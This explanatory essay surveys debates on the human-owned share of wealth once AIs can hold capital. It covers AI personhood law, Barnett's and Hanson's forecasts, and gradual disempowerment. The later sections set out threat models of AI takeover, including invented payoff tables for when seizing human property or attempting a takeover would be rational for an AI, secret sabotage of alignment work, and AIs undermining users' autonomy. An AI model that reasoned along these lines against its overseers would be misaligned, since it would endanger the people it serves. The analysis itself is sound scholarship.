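The schemes that Trammell and Ho rank by how much control they give citizens would also affect ownership differently. A basic income doesn't change who owns capital. A sovereign wealth fund keeps receiving dividends from a company that moves abroad, whereas a government might lose the tax revenue. Under universal basic capital, citizens receive those dividends directly.

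One argument for the stronger schemes is that a basic income may not last. After the Industrial Revolution, employers needed literate workers in cities, who could organise and strike. Once robots do the work, citizens will have nothing to withhold unless they own machines they can switch off. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because every developed country already supports large groups whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. But most people expect to grow old, so it is unclear how far this example applies to people whose work robots have taken over.

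Trammell and Ho offer three possible reasons not to just give people cash and let them buy shares. People might save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, so the benefit of holding a share goes partly to other people. A large fund can also make investments that small savers can't, and can vote its shares as a block.

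A rule against selling the assets would matter most for the human-owned share, because without one people could spend their capital and leave nothing to their children. Even with such a rule, the citizens' share could shrink. Suppose a fund earns 30% a year, compounded continuously, and pays out 3 percentage points of that as dividends, while AIs earn the same return and reinvest all of it. The fund would keep growing, but its size relative to AI wealth would halve about every 23 years.

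Trammell and Patel mainly propose to reduce inequality through progressive taxes on capital. They want these taxes to be worldwide, because capital can escape a national tax by moving abroad. If two countries start with equal capital and one raises its tax, investors might put all their new money in the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Land can't move, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

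Albrecht replies that savers could escape even a worldwide tax by saving less. Firms would then have fewer machines and pay lower wages, so workers would bear the cost. This objection is strongest during the transition, while people still earn wages. In a fully automated economy, the tax would mainly slow growth, a drawback that Trammell and Patel accept.

Some remedies for inequality between people could also reduce humanity's share if AIs could ever own property. Trammell and Patel suggest governments could make the very rich spend a minimum fraction of their wealth. That would stop the thriftiest families' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's, but it would also hold back the humans best able to keep pace with AIs. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objects that consumption taxes fall on people but not on AIs, which don't consume in the ordinary sense.

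### What the law allows today

American law does not recognise AI systems as persons with rights and duties, so an AI cannot own property in its own name in the United States (AI Frontiers, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, 2026). Several states have also ruled out AI personhood in advance. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a category of "electronic persons" that would be liable for harm, but no country seems to have given AIs ownership rights.

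| Jurisdiction | Step taken |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Ban on AI personhood, 2022 |
| North Dakota | Ban, 2023 |
| Utah | Ban, 2024 |
| Tennessee | Ban, April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2, March 2026 |
| Missouri, Ohio, South Carolina, Washington | Bills pending in June 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Bill introduced |
| Kentucky | Legislator proposed a ban, September 2026 |
| Argentina | Government bill to permit AI-run companies, in committee in September 2026 |

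Most of the state dates and the Oklahoma vote come from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Tennessee information comes from AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), and the Kentucky plan comes from James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

Sponsors of the early bans mainly wanted to stop rivers and animals from gaining rights, and AI was an afterthought. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286* still lists AI beside bodies of water, atmospheric gases and the weather. Other bills focus on AI. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. According to AI Frontiers, the recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would specifically bar AI from owning property or holding corporate office.

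The bans change little for now, since AIs had no rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. None expires automatically, but a later legislature could repeal them. Utah's ban also faces a lawsuit from the Nonhuman Rights Project, which argues that it breaches the separation of powers, according to The Regulatory Review.

### How an AI could own things in practice

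A company is already a legal person, and AI Frontiers notes that the bans don't address whether AIs may run one. Oklahoma's bill expressly leaves existing corporations, partnerships and similar bodies alone, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

If a founder writes into her company's rules that it must follow a program's decisions, and then gives up her stake, no person has a claim on the company's money, though the program has no legal title to it either. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who has argued that autonomous code could control a legal entity through private arrangements. One obstacle is that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human. But people can register a limited liability company, another common type of business, in Delaware or Wyoming without naming its owners.

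A trust might serve the same purpose. The trustee holds legal title and has to follow the founder's instructions, which could be to spend the money as an AI advises. An AI could also pay someone to hold a bank account for it. This would be the riskiest arrangement for the AI, because the account would legally belong to that person, who could take the money, and the AI couldn't sue.

Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make decisions through software, often on a blockchain. Tennessee has therefore denied AIs personhood while giving legal status to organisations governed by an algorithm.

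Argentina may go furthest. Daily Maverick's *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Javier Milei announced a "non-human corporation" that AI agents would own and operate. Human shareholders would be allowed but not required. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AIs a master key to the financial and political system, with no human to hold accountable. Milei answered that AIs inside the legal system would be easier to govern, because authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them.

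The bill itself is more cautious. Its "automated company" could operate without employees but would need a human administrator to oversee it (CNA, *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*). It would also need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*). The bill also provides for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose rules AI agents could write (Pessarini, *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*).

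These safeguards concern who supervises the company and who pays for any damage it causes, but the human-owned share of the economy depends on who owns the company. If Argentina allowed a company with no human shareholders, its profits could accumulate outside human ownership even if a human administrator checked every decision.

Arbel and colleagues propose a different kind of AI-run company, which would always have human owners. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A human owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and the manager could issue narrower permissions to other AIs, such as one to make purchases of up to $100. A bank would check the permission without needing to work out which AI was using it. Owners would have to disclose who they were, and changes of ownership would take effect only once publicly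 recorded. Eventually, the law would require AIs to act through A-corps to do business with the public.

A-corps are meant to make AIs accountable. If an AI caused harm, victims could trace the AI to an A-corp and its owner. AIs that relied on the A-corp's money and computing power would also have something to lose by breaking the law. This incentive is part of a broader case for giving AIs property rights.

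Humans would legally own all of an economy of A-corps, though AIs would make nearly all the decisions. Owners could take out the profits or close the company. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might rationally offer the AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. A register would still list those assets as human property.

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal could therefore leave AIs in charge of a large part of the economy. They respond that the gains from automation must go to someone, quite possibly a few AI developers if nothing changes, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

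It is less certain that a register would keep ownership visible. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage people from setting up a separate A-corp for every AI. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank is more pessimistic. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can make minimum capital rules for each entity ineffective by splitting their business among many entities that hold little money. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose AI personhood altogether and recommend that natural persons keep control, which would protect people's power over companies as well as their ownership of them.

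### If AIs could own capital

Zvi agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusions follow from their premises, but finds the premises implausible. He says they assume, without stating it, that humans remain the main owners of capital, that humans can still invest sensibly when AIs far outthink them, and that everyone respects private property on any scale, up to whole galaxies.

He sees a problem whether or not AIs can own property. Without property rights, AIs will have great difficulty doing business, and the property system may stop working well. But if AIs can own property, they will get the best returns and end up with all the capital, even if nobody takes anything from humans. In a comment on the essay, Kulveit similarly objected that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero because AIs would know more than people about new kinds of assets.

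AIs might not need better returns than humans to gain a larger share of wealth. Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget to get equally good investment advice from AI, so a person could match an AI investor by hiring one. But of the traits they expect to decide who ends up owning the most, only starting out rich clearly favours humans. An AI could be more patient than any family, and they remark that it may be much easier to commit an AI to a plan than a person. If so, humans' initial wealth would only delay the fall in their share.

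Trammell and Patel don't answer this directly in their essay, because they asked a narrower question. They explored what follows from Piketty's model of inequality if growth comes to depend on capital alone, and they said they wouldn't include every other implication of advanced AI. For this exercise, they assumed that human property rights would survive. Their account of inequality between people could be correct even if humans as a group lost most of their wealth.

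If AIs own nothing, they have no wealth to grow, so the human share stays at 100%. But once AIs own even 0.01% of all wealth, the human share falls whenever AI wealth grows faster than human wealth. Anyone who expects humans to keep almost everything must therefore believe either that AIs will own nothing anywhere or that something will keep their wealth from outgrowing human wealth. The decline could start if a single country allowed companies without human shareholders.

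## The view that the share falls peacefully and people live well

Matthew Barnett expects humans to end up with a small part of the economy but live well anyway. In his forecast, AI speeds up economic growth, and artificial minds and people who upgrade their own cognition come to hold most of the world's wealth, political influence and social power. People who don't upgrade matter less and less by almost any measure. They lose their jobs but have time to prepare, and they either retire in comfort or join the AIs by moving their minds onto computers.

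Barnett thinks retired humans would keep trading with AIs, as pensioners now use income from property and government benefits to buy goods and services. He also expects a series of deep legal reforms that bring non-human minds into the law. Humans would keep substantial rights under the new system without owning everything or running all of it.

The forecast doesn't require AIs to share human values. Barnett's example is an AI that cares only about paperclips. A person hires it, it does the job well, and it spends its wages on paperclips, so both sides gain. One critic answered that such an AI is misaligned and merely finds cooperation useful. The disagreement is partly about what "misaligned" means, but if cooperation stopped being useful to the AI, its values would give it no reason to continue.

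### Rising living standards without wages

How well people live depends on the size of the economy as well as on their share of it. Let G be the factor by which total income grows, and let s here be the human share of income. Human income then changes by a factor of s × G. Since humans receive all income today, people as a group come out ahead if

s > 1/G

Biological humans would be as well off as before with 10% of all income if the economy grew tenfold, or with 0.1% if it grew a thousandfold, provided that land and other scarce goods didn't become much more expensive.

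Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, call tenfold growth a very conservative estimate of what full automation would bring, because an AI workforce could grow to trillions while the human workforce grows slowly. If American tax revenue rose in proportion, they say, the government could fix the funding shortfall in Social Security pensions, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult over $150,000 a year. Paying that to roughly 270 million adults would cost about $40 trillion a year, which is more than the whole American economy produces today but under 15% of what a tenfold economy would produce.

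Barnett and colleagues compare such a society to Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, and most welfare benefits go only to citizens, who can retire at 50 and whose minimum pension is worth over $5,700 a month. But the Qatari state also backs its citizens with its police and its power to deport workers. Retired humans would have that backing only if they kept political power, which Barnett expects them to lose. The comparison therefore fits a world in which humans own the AIs better than it fits his forecast.

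The essay cites the decline of child labour as a historical precedent. Farm children once started work as young as five. Machines then made families rich enough to do without their children's wages, and laws against child labour followed. Rich countries have also raised public social spending from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% in the 21st. Barnett and colleagues expect this trend to continue until nobody needs to work. The precedent suggests that a rich society can afford to support people who don't work, but it is weaker evidence that AIs would choose to do so, since parents loved the children they supported, and those children grew up to work and pay taxes.

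Most families own some assets, such as a house or a pension fund, and the essay argues that even small holdings would probably pay for a comfortable retirement in a much richer world. People who own almost nothing might lead dreary lives or starve, but Barnett and colleagues consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

They also doubt that the wealthy could block redistribution, because campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote, and if the rich controlled politics, they would have abolished progressive income taxes long ago. This is reasonable evidence about human billionaires in countries where everyone else votes and most adults work, but much weaker evidence about AIs that hold most of the political influence. Barnett and colleagues also have a stake in the question, because they published the essay through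 Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible.

### The Age of Em

The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed picture of a rich, retired humanity in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that the first cheap human-level AI will be emulations of human brains, or "ems". An employer can train one em for a job and then copy it a million times.

Copying ems makes labour plentiful, so wages fall. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 people have provided brain scans and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. Few humans could compete, except in serving other humans. Hanson still expects wages to make up a larger fraction of world income than they do now, the opposite of Trammell's forecast, but biological humans would earn almost none of those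 wages because they would go to ems.

Hanson's working assumption is that the economy doubles every month. He bases this on how long factories might take to reproduce themselves and on the size of earlier jumps in growth, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. At that rate, the economy would be about 17 million times larger after two years. His colleague Bryan Caplan, also an economist, finds this absurd. On Econlib (2016), he points to obstacles such as zoning rules and scarce natural resources, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

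In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says all humans would quickly have to retire, but collectively they would be rich and "get richer fast". Ems would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to people, at least for a while. Individuals without property, charity or government support would probably starve, so he advises everyone to hold assets or insurance before ems arrive.

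In a passage that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, the book also predicts that human wealth will grow rapidly but eventually become only a small fraction of the total. Hanson blames "human incompetence, impatience, inattention, and inefficiency". People choose worse investments than ems do (a lower return, r, in the growth equation) and spend more of their investment income (higher consumption, C).

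Hanson wrote in *Caplan on Age of Em* that biological humans could own most of the em world for a while, and in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the fraction of income they control "slowly falls". But "slowly" is hard to interpret when the economy doubles every month and the whole era may last only a year or two.

Suppose ems start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth doubles every month for two years. If human wealth doubles only every two months, humans end up about 4,100 times richer and own 2.4% of the total. If human wealth instead grows at nine-tenths of the em rate, humans end up about 3 million times richer and still own 95%. The human share could therefore collapse during the em era or stay high throughout it, depending on how well people invest and how much they spend.

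Hanson expects groups of ems copied from the same person, which he calls clans, to pool their finances and buy into firms. This is how workers on near-subsistence wages could end up owning so much. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, describes resources flowing increasingly to companies and institutions that ems control.

Caplan rejects this part of the forecast. He thinks employers would copy the most docile and hard-working people they could find, and that humans would own these ems and so keep 100% of the wealth, however badly they invested. Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. The book adds that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, since an em would earn little more than its upkeep. The share humans kept would then depend mainly on who owned the hardware, the land and the firms.

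In an earlier conversation that Caplan described on Econlib, he and Hanson agreed that humans could go on living well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to keep running. Caplan objects to Hanson's description of such people as "marginalized" because he thinks they would be fabulously wealthy and, as owners, ultimately in charge.

### A small risk in every generation

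Hanson gives two reasons why ems might leave humans and their property alone. Today's workers don't kill retired people and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because workers have social ties to retirees. Ems might rely on the same systems as humans and keep some social ties to them. Ems would also retire, because their minds would gradually lose flexibility.

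Barnett makes a similar argument about AIs in general. Newer models will make each AI obsolete, so an AI has reason to oppose a custom of robbing the obsolete. A critic replied that one AI's restraint would hardly affect the custom, so that AI might as well join in the robbery. Barnett answered that laws would punish theft by a single AI, whereas taking everything from humans would require a collective decision, which most AIs would have reason to oppose. But AIs could adopt a custom that protected obsolete AIs but not humans.

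Caplan's objection concerns how often humans would have to rely on this restraint. If each generation of ems has a probability q of seizing human property, the chance that it happens within n generations is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Caplan sets q at 0.5% and puts the risk at around 40% per human year, because ems think so fast that they experience millennia in that time.

His figure of 40% in one year implies about 100 generations a year. Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it experiences 1,000 years in one calendar year. At 25 years per generation, that is 40 generations, which gives a risk of 18% in one year and 33% over two. To reach 40% in one year, the ems would have to run faster or have shorter generations.

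Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era. Caplan wrote back on Econlib that his argument implied humans would probably be wiped out about a year into that era, and asked Hanson where it went wrong. Hanson accepts part of the point in his book, where he notes that instability in em civilisation limits how long humans and slow, retired ems can expect to live.

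The calculation assumes a made-up risk that stays the same in every generation. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or zero should put the chance of seizure at about 20% over 100 generations, and never above 50%, however many generations pass. However, Caplan suggests in a further post on Econlib that the risk would rise over time, because ems would soon form a separate identity and have fewer ties to humans. But he doesn't expect this disaster, because he expects the ems to be docile.

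Barnett doubts that faster thinking would bring more frequent wars. As he recalls the evidence, wars did not become much more frequent as economies grew, even though people made far more decisions each year. He also expects AIs to give up some speed for better judgement, noting that GPT-4 produced text more slowly than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. A critic replied that economic growth has never made anyone think even ten times faster, so the history of human wars is weak evidence about minds that run 1,000 times faster. The critic seems right, but the same lack of precedent makes Caplan's 0.5% a guess.

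### Why an AI might prefer trade to conquest

Barnett thinks any AI, or united group of AIs, is unlikely to be able to seize everything. Wealth, national power and company revenue are very unequally distributed, but a single party rarely holds more than 80% of any of them. AIs from rival projects would have different aims, and even copies of the same model might each pursue their own interests. If AIs gradually became better at acting together, people would notice and could respond.

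One critic objected that AIs could take resources from humans while competing with one another, just as Spain conquered much of the New World while squabbling with England. Barnett sees colonial conquest as war between societies with separate laws and little shared history. He expects AIs to inherit human laws and customs, which would give humans some protection.

He also argues that even an AI able to take everything might gain more from trade. War destroys resources and can fail, and each ally added while planning one increases the risk of exposure. A highly skilled AI could instead get rich lawfully and buy what it wanted. As humans become weaker, they are easier to defeat, but there is also less to gain from defeating them.

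A simple model shows how this argument depends on the human-owned share of wealth, s. Suppose AIs own everything that humans don't. An attack succeeds with probability p and destroys a fraction d of all wealth, and a failed attack leaves the AIs with nothing. If they care only about their expected wealth, attacking pays when p(1 − d) is greater than 1 − s, or

s > 1 − p(1 − d)

The numbers below are invented.

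| Chance of success | Wealth destroyed | An attack pays if humans own more than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 28% |
| 99% | 5% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In this model, a falling share makes humans safer, because it leaves AIs less to take. AIs have the most to gain from seizing human property while humans still own nearly everything, although AIs might then be too weak to win. Humans who owned more than the threshold could also avoid a war by handing over the excess, which would lower their share.

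Barnett's critics think an AI could lose very little by going to war. An AI that could build vast solar collectors around the sun might hardly care if a war on Earth delayed it by 50 years. As p approaches 100% and d approaches zero, the threshold falls towards zero, so even a tiny human holding becomes worth seizing.

Humans could also build new AIs with rival goals, so they might remain a threat however little they owned. If leaving humans free would cost the AIs an expected 1% of their future wealth, then with the figures in the bottom row, an attack would benefit the AIs even if humans owned nothing. But stopping people from building rivals, while letting them keep their property, might cost the AIs less than an attack.

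An AI with an advantage over humans might also expect to lose it soon, because people were learning to build AIs that shared human values or because newer models were about to replace it. It would then have to act quickly, and another of Barnett's critics doubts that a peaceful agreement could transfer so much power within a few years. If AIs acquired over 95% of all capital but had no say in politics, human governments might tax or confiscate it. Giving AIs a say would probably mean abandoning the rule of one person, one vote.

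Barnett considers this a much stronger argument for a violent takeover than the others. He has put the chance of such a takeover at perhaps 10% over the next 50 years. He still doubts that AIs with different values would unite against humans. He proposes building flexible institutions and giving AIs legal rights, so that they have less reason to revolt. By this reasoning, the American bans on AI personhood could make conflict more likely, even if they helped keep the human-owned share high.

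### Is a smaller human share a loss?

Barnett also argues that if sophisticated AIs with goals of their own deserve moral consideration, they may deserve to inherit the future just as human children do. He says people with strong loyalty to the human species will naturally regret its shrinking share of wealth and influence. He compares humanity to the 18th-century aristocracy, many of whose members gained personally from the changes that weakened their class. He admits that his moral view is extremely unpopular but expects it to win more support over time.

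Hanson also calls ems his readers' descendants. Caplan thinks people's descendants are biological humans, and he sees little reason to think a simulation would be conscious, so he complains that Hanson hardly discusses the lives that matter most. Someone who shares Caplan's doubts would think that wealth passed to ems goes to owners who probably can't enjoy it.

One critic said Barnett's position amounts to surrendering in advance to whoever takes over. The critic argued that anyone can make a takeover desirable by deciding to value the winner, and could learn to be happy with any outcome the same way. The critic expects Barnett's view to become popular mainly among AIs, and worries more about whether AIs will include humans in their moral circle.

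This objection would be decisive if AIs deserved the future simply because they had won it. Barnett could avoid it with a standard that some winners would fail. The qualities he mentions, agency and sophistication, don't provide one, because a ruthless AI could have both. A better standard might be whether an AI can enjoy its life and treats others decently. The moral defence would then cover only some futures with a small human share.

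If we give AIs moral weight, we also have to count the lives of those that own nothing. Caplan thinks that if ems were conscious, their lives would be hard, perhaps even hellish. Hanson replies that poor ems needn't suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and he expects most of them to find their lives good. But most of his ems would be temporary copies that last a few hours before they end or retire, and a few clans could own nearly everything.

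## The view that a falling share means loss of control

Some of Barnett's critics accept that AIs could end up with most of the world's wealth, but expect people to lose control of their future as a result. They describe two ways this could happen. One is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through ordinary decisions by companies, governments and consumers, without any AI planning a coup. The other is a deliberate seizure of power by misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with what people want. AIs that obeyed their owners would not attempt a seizure, but they might not prevent gradual disempowerment.

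### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people underrate it because no society has ever been without it.

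People can buy coffee because others pay them wages for their work. If AI does the work, most of that money goes elsewhere. A company needs years to train a person but can copy a trained AI almost at once. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes make people more expensive to hire and mostly don't apply to AI. Expecting automation also speeds it up, because people stop training for jobs they think will disappear.

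Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Kulveit and colleagues also say that the need for educated workers helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government could ignore its citizens with much less risk to itself. It might also use AI surveillance to stop revolts before they began.

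Culture has depended on people too, because ideas and customs needed human minds to spread. Harmful ideologies have often flourished, but one that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their society failed. AIs that write, share and respond to cultural material could remove that limit by letting an ideology survive without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of prompting could make unrelated models behave the same way. The harm was small, and Sydney spread partly because people found it fascinating, so the case is only weak evidence that culture could continue without people.

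### How losses spread

A government can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain a government, but companies can also influence both in ways that harm people. The tobacco industry spent money for decades to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could similarly lobby for looser rules and promote the idea that automation is good, then use the extra profits to do more of both.

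Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. People can still buy things, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their work. If a general strike halves the income from human work, a government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxing that income loses 40% of its revenue, while one that gets only 5% loses 2.5%.

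Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of this view. Political scientists call a country a rentier state when its government is funded mainly by income from a resource instead of taxes on its citizens. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman have little say in government but are fairly well off. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is therefore wrong to claim that they, like most Venezuelans, live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. These countries are better evidence that people lose political influence when a government doesn't need their taxes than that people become poor. But oil-rich governments still need human soldiers and officials, so automation could weaken people's position further.

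The paper recommends taxing AI use now, while governments still have a reason to care about workers. Such a tax could also make governments dependent on AI revenue sooner. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests using AI taxes to give everyone an invested sum from which they could spend only the returns. Their income would no longer depend on a yearly political decision, though they would still need the government to enforce their property rights.

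David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects governments to restrict political freedom too. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that countries can tolerate protests today because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do and had AIs to help them organise, a government might restrict protest to avoid collapse. It would also have less reason to let people move around freely, since nobody would need them at work. Wiblin noticed a tension, since people would lose political power just as they became more capable activists. Duvenaud agreed and said their effectiveness would provoke the crackdown.

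### Keeping the title and losing control

Kulveit, replying to Davidson, noted that His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. People could similarly own AI-run companies and be legally entitled to the profits but have little say in how the companies made or used them. One commenter objected that kings lost their powers through revolts and executions, which looks more like a seizure than a gradual process.

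Kulveit also questions how secure legal ownership would be. In *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), he points out that a property right is often just a row in a database that a government or company maintains. The owner relies on the state to notice violations and to be willing and able to stop them. An economic model that assumes secure property therefore also makes assumptions about who governs and who controls the police.

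In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi expects humans to lose legal ownership as well as control. He thinks that even if AIs reliably did what their users and developers wanted, people would voluntarily hand them more and more power until AIs controlled the future and an ever-growing share of its resources. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive this for long.

People can delegate decisions without losing control of them. A patient can let a surgeon decide where to cut and still refuse the operation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and counts people as permanently disempowered only if their score is low and they have permanently lost any realistic way of raising it. By this standard, shareholders who never look at their AI managers' decisions still have control if they could replace the managers and survive the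 competition. They have lost control if every possible replacement would run the company the same way.

Evidence about how people behave when they rely on machines is limited. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, cites a 1999 experiment in which people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none. He also cites a 2026 study of conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude, in which Sharma and colleagues found patterns of the AI undermining users' autonomy. The potential for this appeared to be increasing. These findings concern individuals and don't show that a parliament would lose the ability to change its laws. Collins also notes that statistical predictions have outperformed human judgement in some areas since the 1950s, so refusing to delegate can also lead to worse decisions.

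### Would everyone lose control?

Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence this way, but doubts that everyone would. Wages might disappear, but a small fraction of humans would still own the capital, and capable AIs could invest it for them. Even if AIs earned wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of the computers they ran on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at over 50%. Davidson therefore expects extreme inequality between humans. He guesses that a future in which AIs do what people want but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AIs.

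His central question is why the people at the top would let it happen. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If they had truthful and very intelligent advisers, the advisers would warn them, and the leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement.

Kulveit doubts that the heads of states and large companies are really in charge. He thinks they often serve the institution more than it serves them. If a government's AIs served the institution rather than the president personally, the president might approve decisions that no human had made. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AIs' goals, or why AIs loyal to the state wouldn't pursue its formal purposes, such as protecting its citizens.

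Another of the paper's co-authors thinks leaders might understand the danger and accept it. A ruler could take a deal that offered a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI would take over. Each leader who accepted would pressure the others, because a leader who refused might lose power much sooner. Leaders who wanted to stop could also fail to agree on how to divide the benefits of cooperating.

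Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about culture. Davidson thinks that people who keep their money will choose culture that is good for them, and that others will copy those who flourish. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want to buy in the first place. He points out that anonymous accounts whose owners have almost no money can influence what Elon Musk thinks. In *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, he compares people dealing with far more capable AIs to five-year-olds, because parents can often change what a five-year-old wants just by explaining the consequences.

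Davidson then tried to build the most convincing version of gradual disempowerment. In his version, AIs don't seek power but do have goals of their own. People who use them get ahead of people who don't, even though the AIs put over 99% of their effort into their own projects. Users prefer AIs that flatter them, so developers stop offering ones that tell uncomfortable truths. Many people come to believe it is fine for AIs to inherit the world, partly because this belief justifies what they are already doing. A minority invests more carefully but ends up with less than 1% of global wealth.

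Davidson found this argument coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought such large changes were unlikely. The argument depends on AIs staying slightly misaligned for years, even while millions of them are available to work on fixing the misalignment. He argued that people could use AIs reliable enough to help with this work to make later AIs more reliable. If the AIs secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be closer to a seizure of power.

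Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would fight back. He argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but omit the feedback that could slow or reverse the decline. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which he says has rarely happened in history. He expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives.

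Arbel and colleagues also count on a political response to their AI-run corporations. People would still have the vote, so they could ban AIs from critical industries, let an AI company grow only if it had a record of trustworthy behaviour, or require developers to train AIs in different ways so that the AIs didn't all share the same goals. Duvenaud expects candidates to promise these protections and then fail to deliver them, because their countries would fall behind rivals without such limits.

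Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. People would have a much better chance if they acted while workers could still stop production than if they waited until they had lost their jobs and faced an automated police force.

### When a takeover would be rational

Duvenaud thinks the most likely future combines the two dangers. People would get some way into gradual disempowerment, and then misaligned AIs would take over more quickly. The philosopher Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks what would make an AI rationally choose to attempt this. He gives three groups of conditions:

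- The AI can make complicated plans, acts on them and carries them through. It also considers plans that involve taking over.
- It cares about causing some outcome in the world, and cares over a long enough period. An AI that only wants to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from taking over the world if that would take longer.
- Its incentives favour the attempt.

Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet most of the conditions in the first two groups, because a system needs such abilities and goals to run a business or plan a birthday party. He is less sure that AIs will care about the distant future. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he says AIs' incentives to seek power will depend on how easy a takeover is and how well people can control AIs.

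He breaks the incentives into five factors, which fit into a simple inequality. Let p be the chance of success, A the value the AI places on having taken over, F the value it places on a failed attempt, and B the value of the best alternative that doesn't involve taking over. Let I be how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. An attempt is rational if

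pA + (1 − p)F − I > B

or equivalently, when A is greater than F, if

p > (B + I − F) / (A − F)

The values below are invented.

| Situation | A | F | B | I | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 60 | 5 | over 65% |
| Failure is much worse for the AI | 100 | −100 | 60 | 5 | over 82.5% |
| The AI has poor lawful prospects | 100 | 0 | 20 | 5 | over 25% |
| The AI strongly dislikes lying and killing | 100 | 0 | 60 | 45 | never rational |

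According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI takeover relies heavily on the assumption that some AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. As an AI's chance of success approaches 100%, the consequences of failure stop mattering to its decision. With many routes available, it could also avoid the ones it disliked. For example, an AI that won't lie might find a plan that involves nothing it considers lying. If takeover is difficult, however, even imperfect training against deception and violence could make the attempt irrational.

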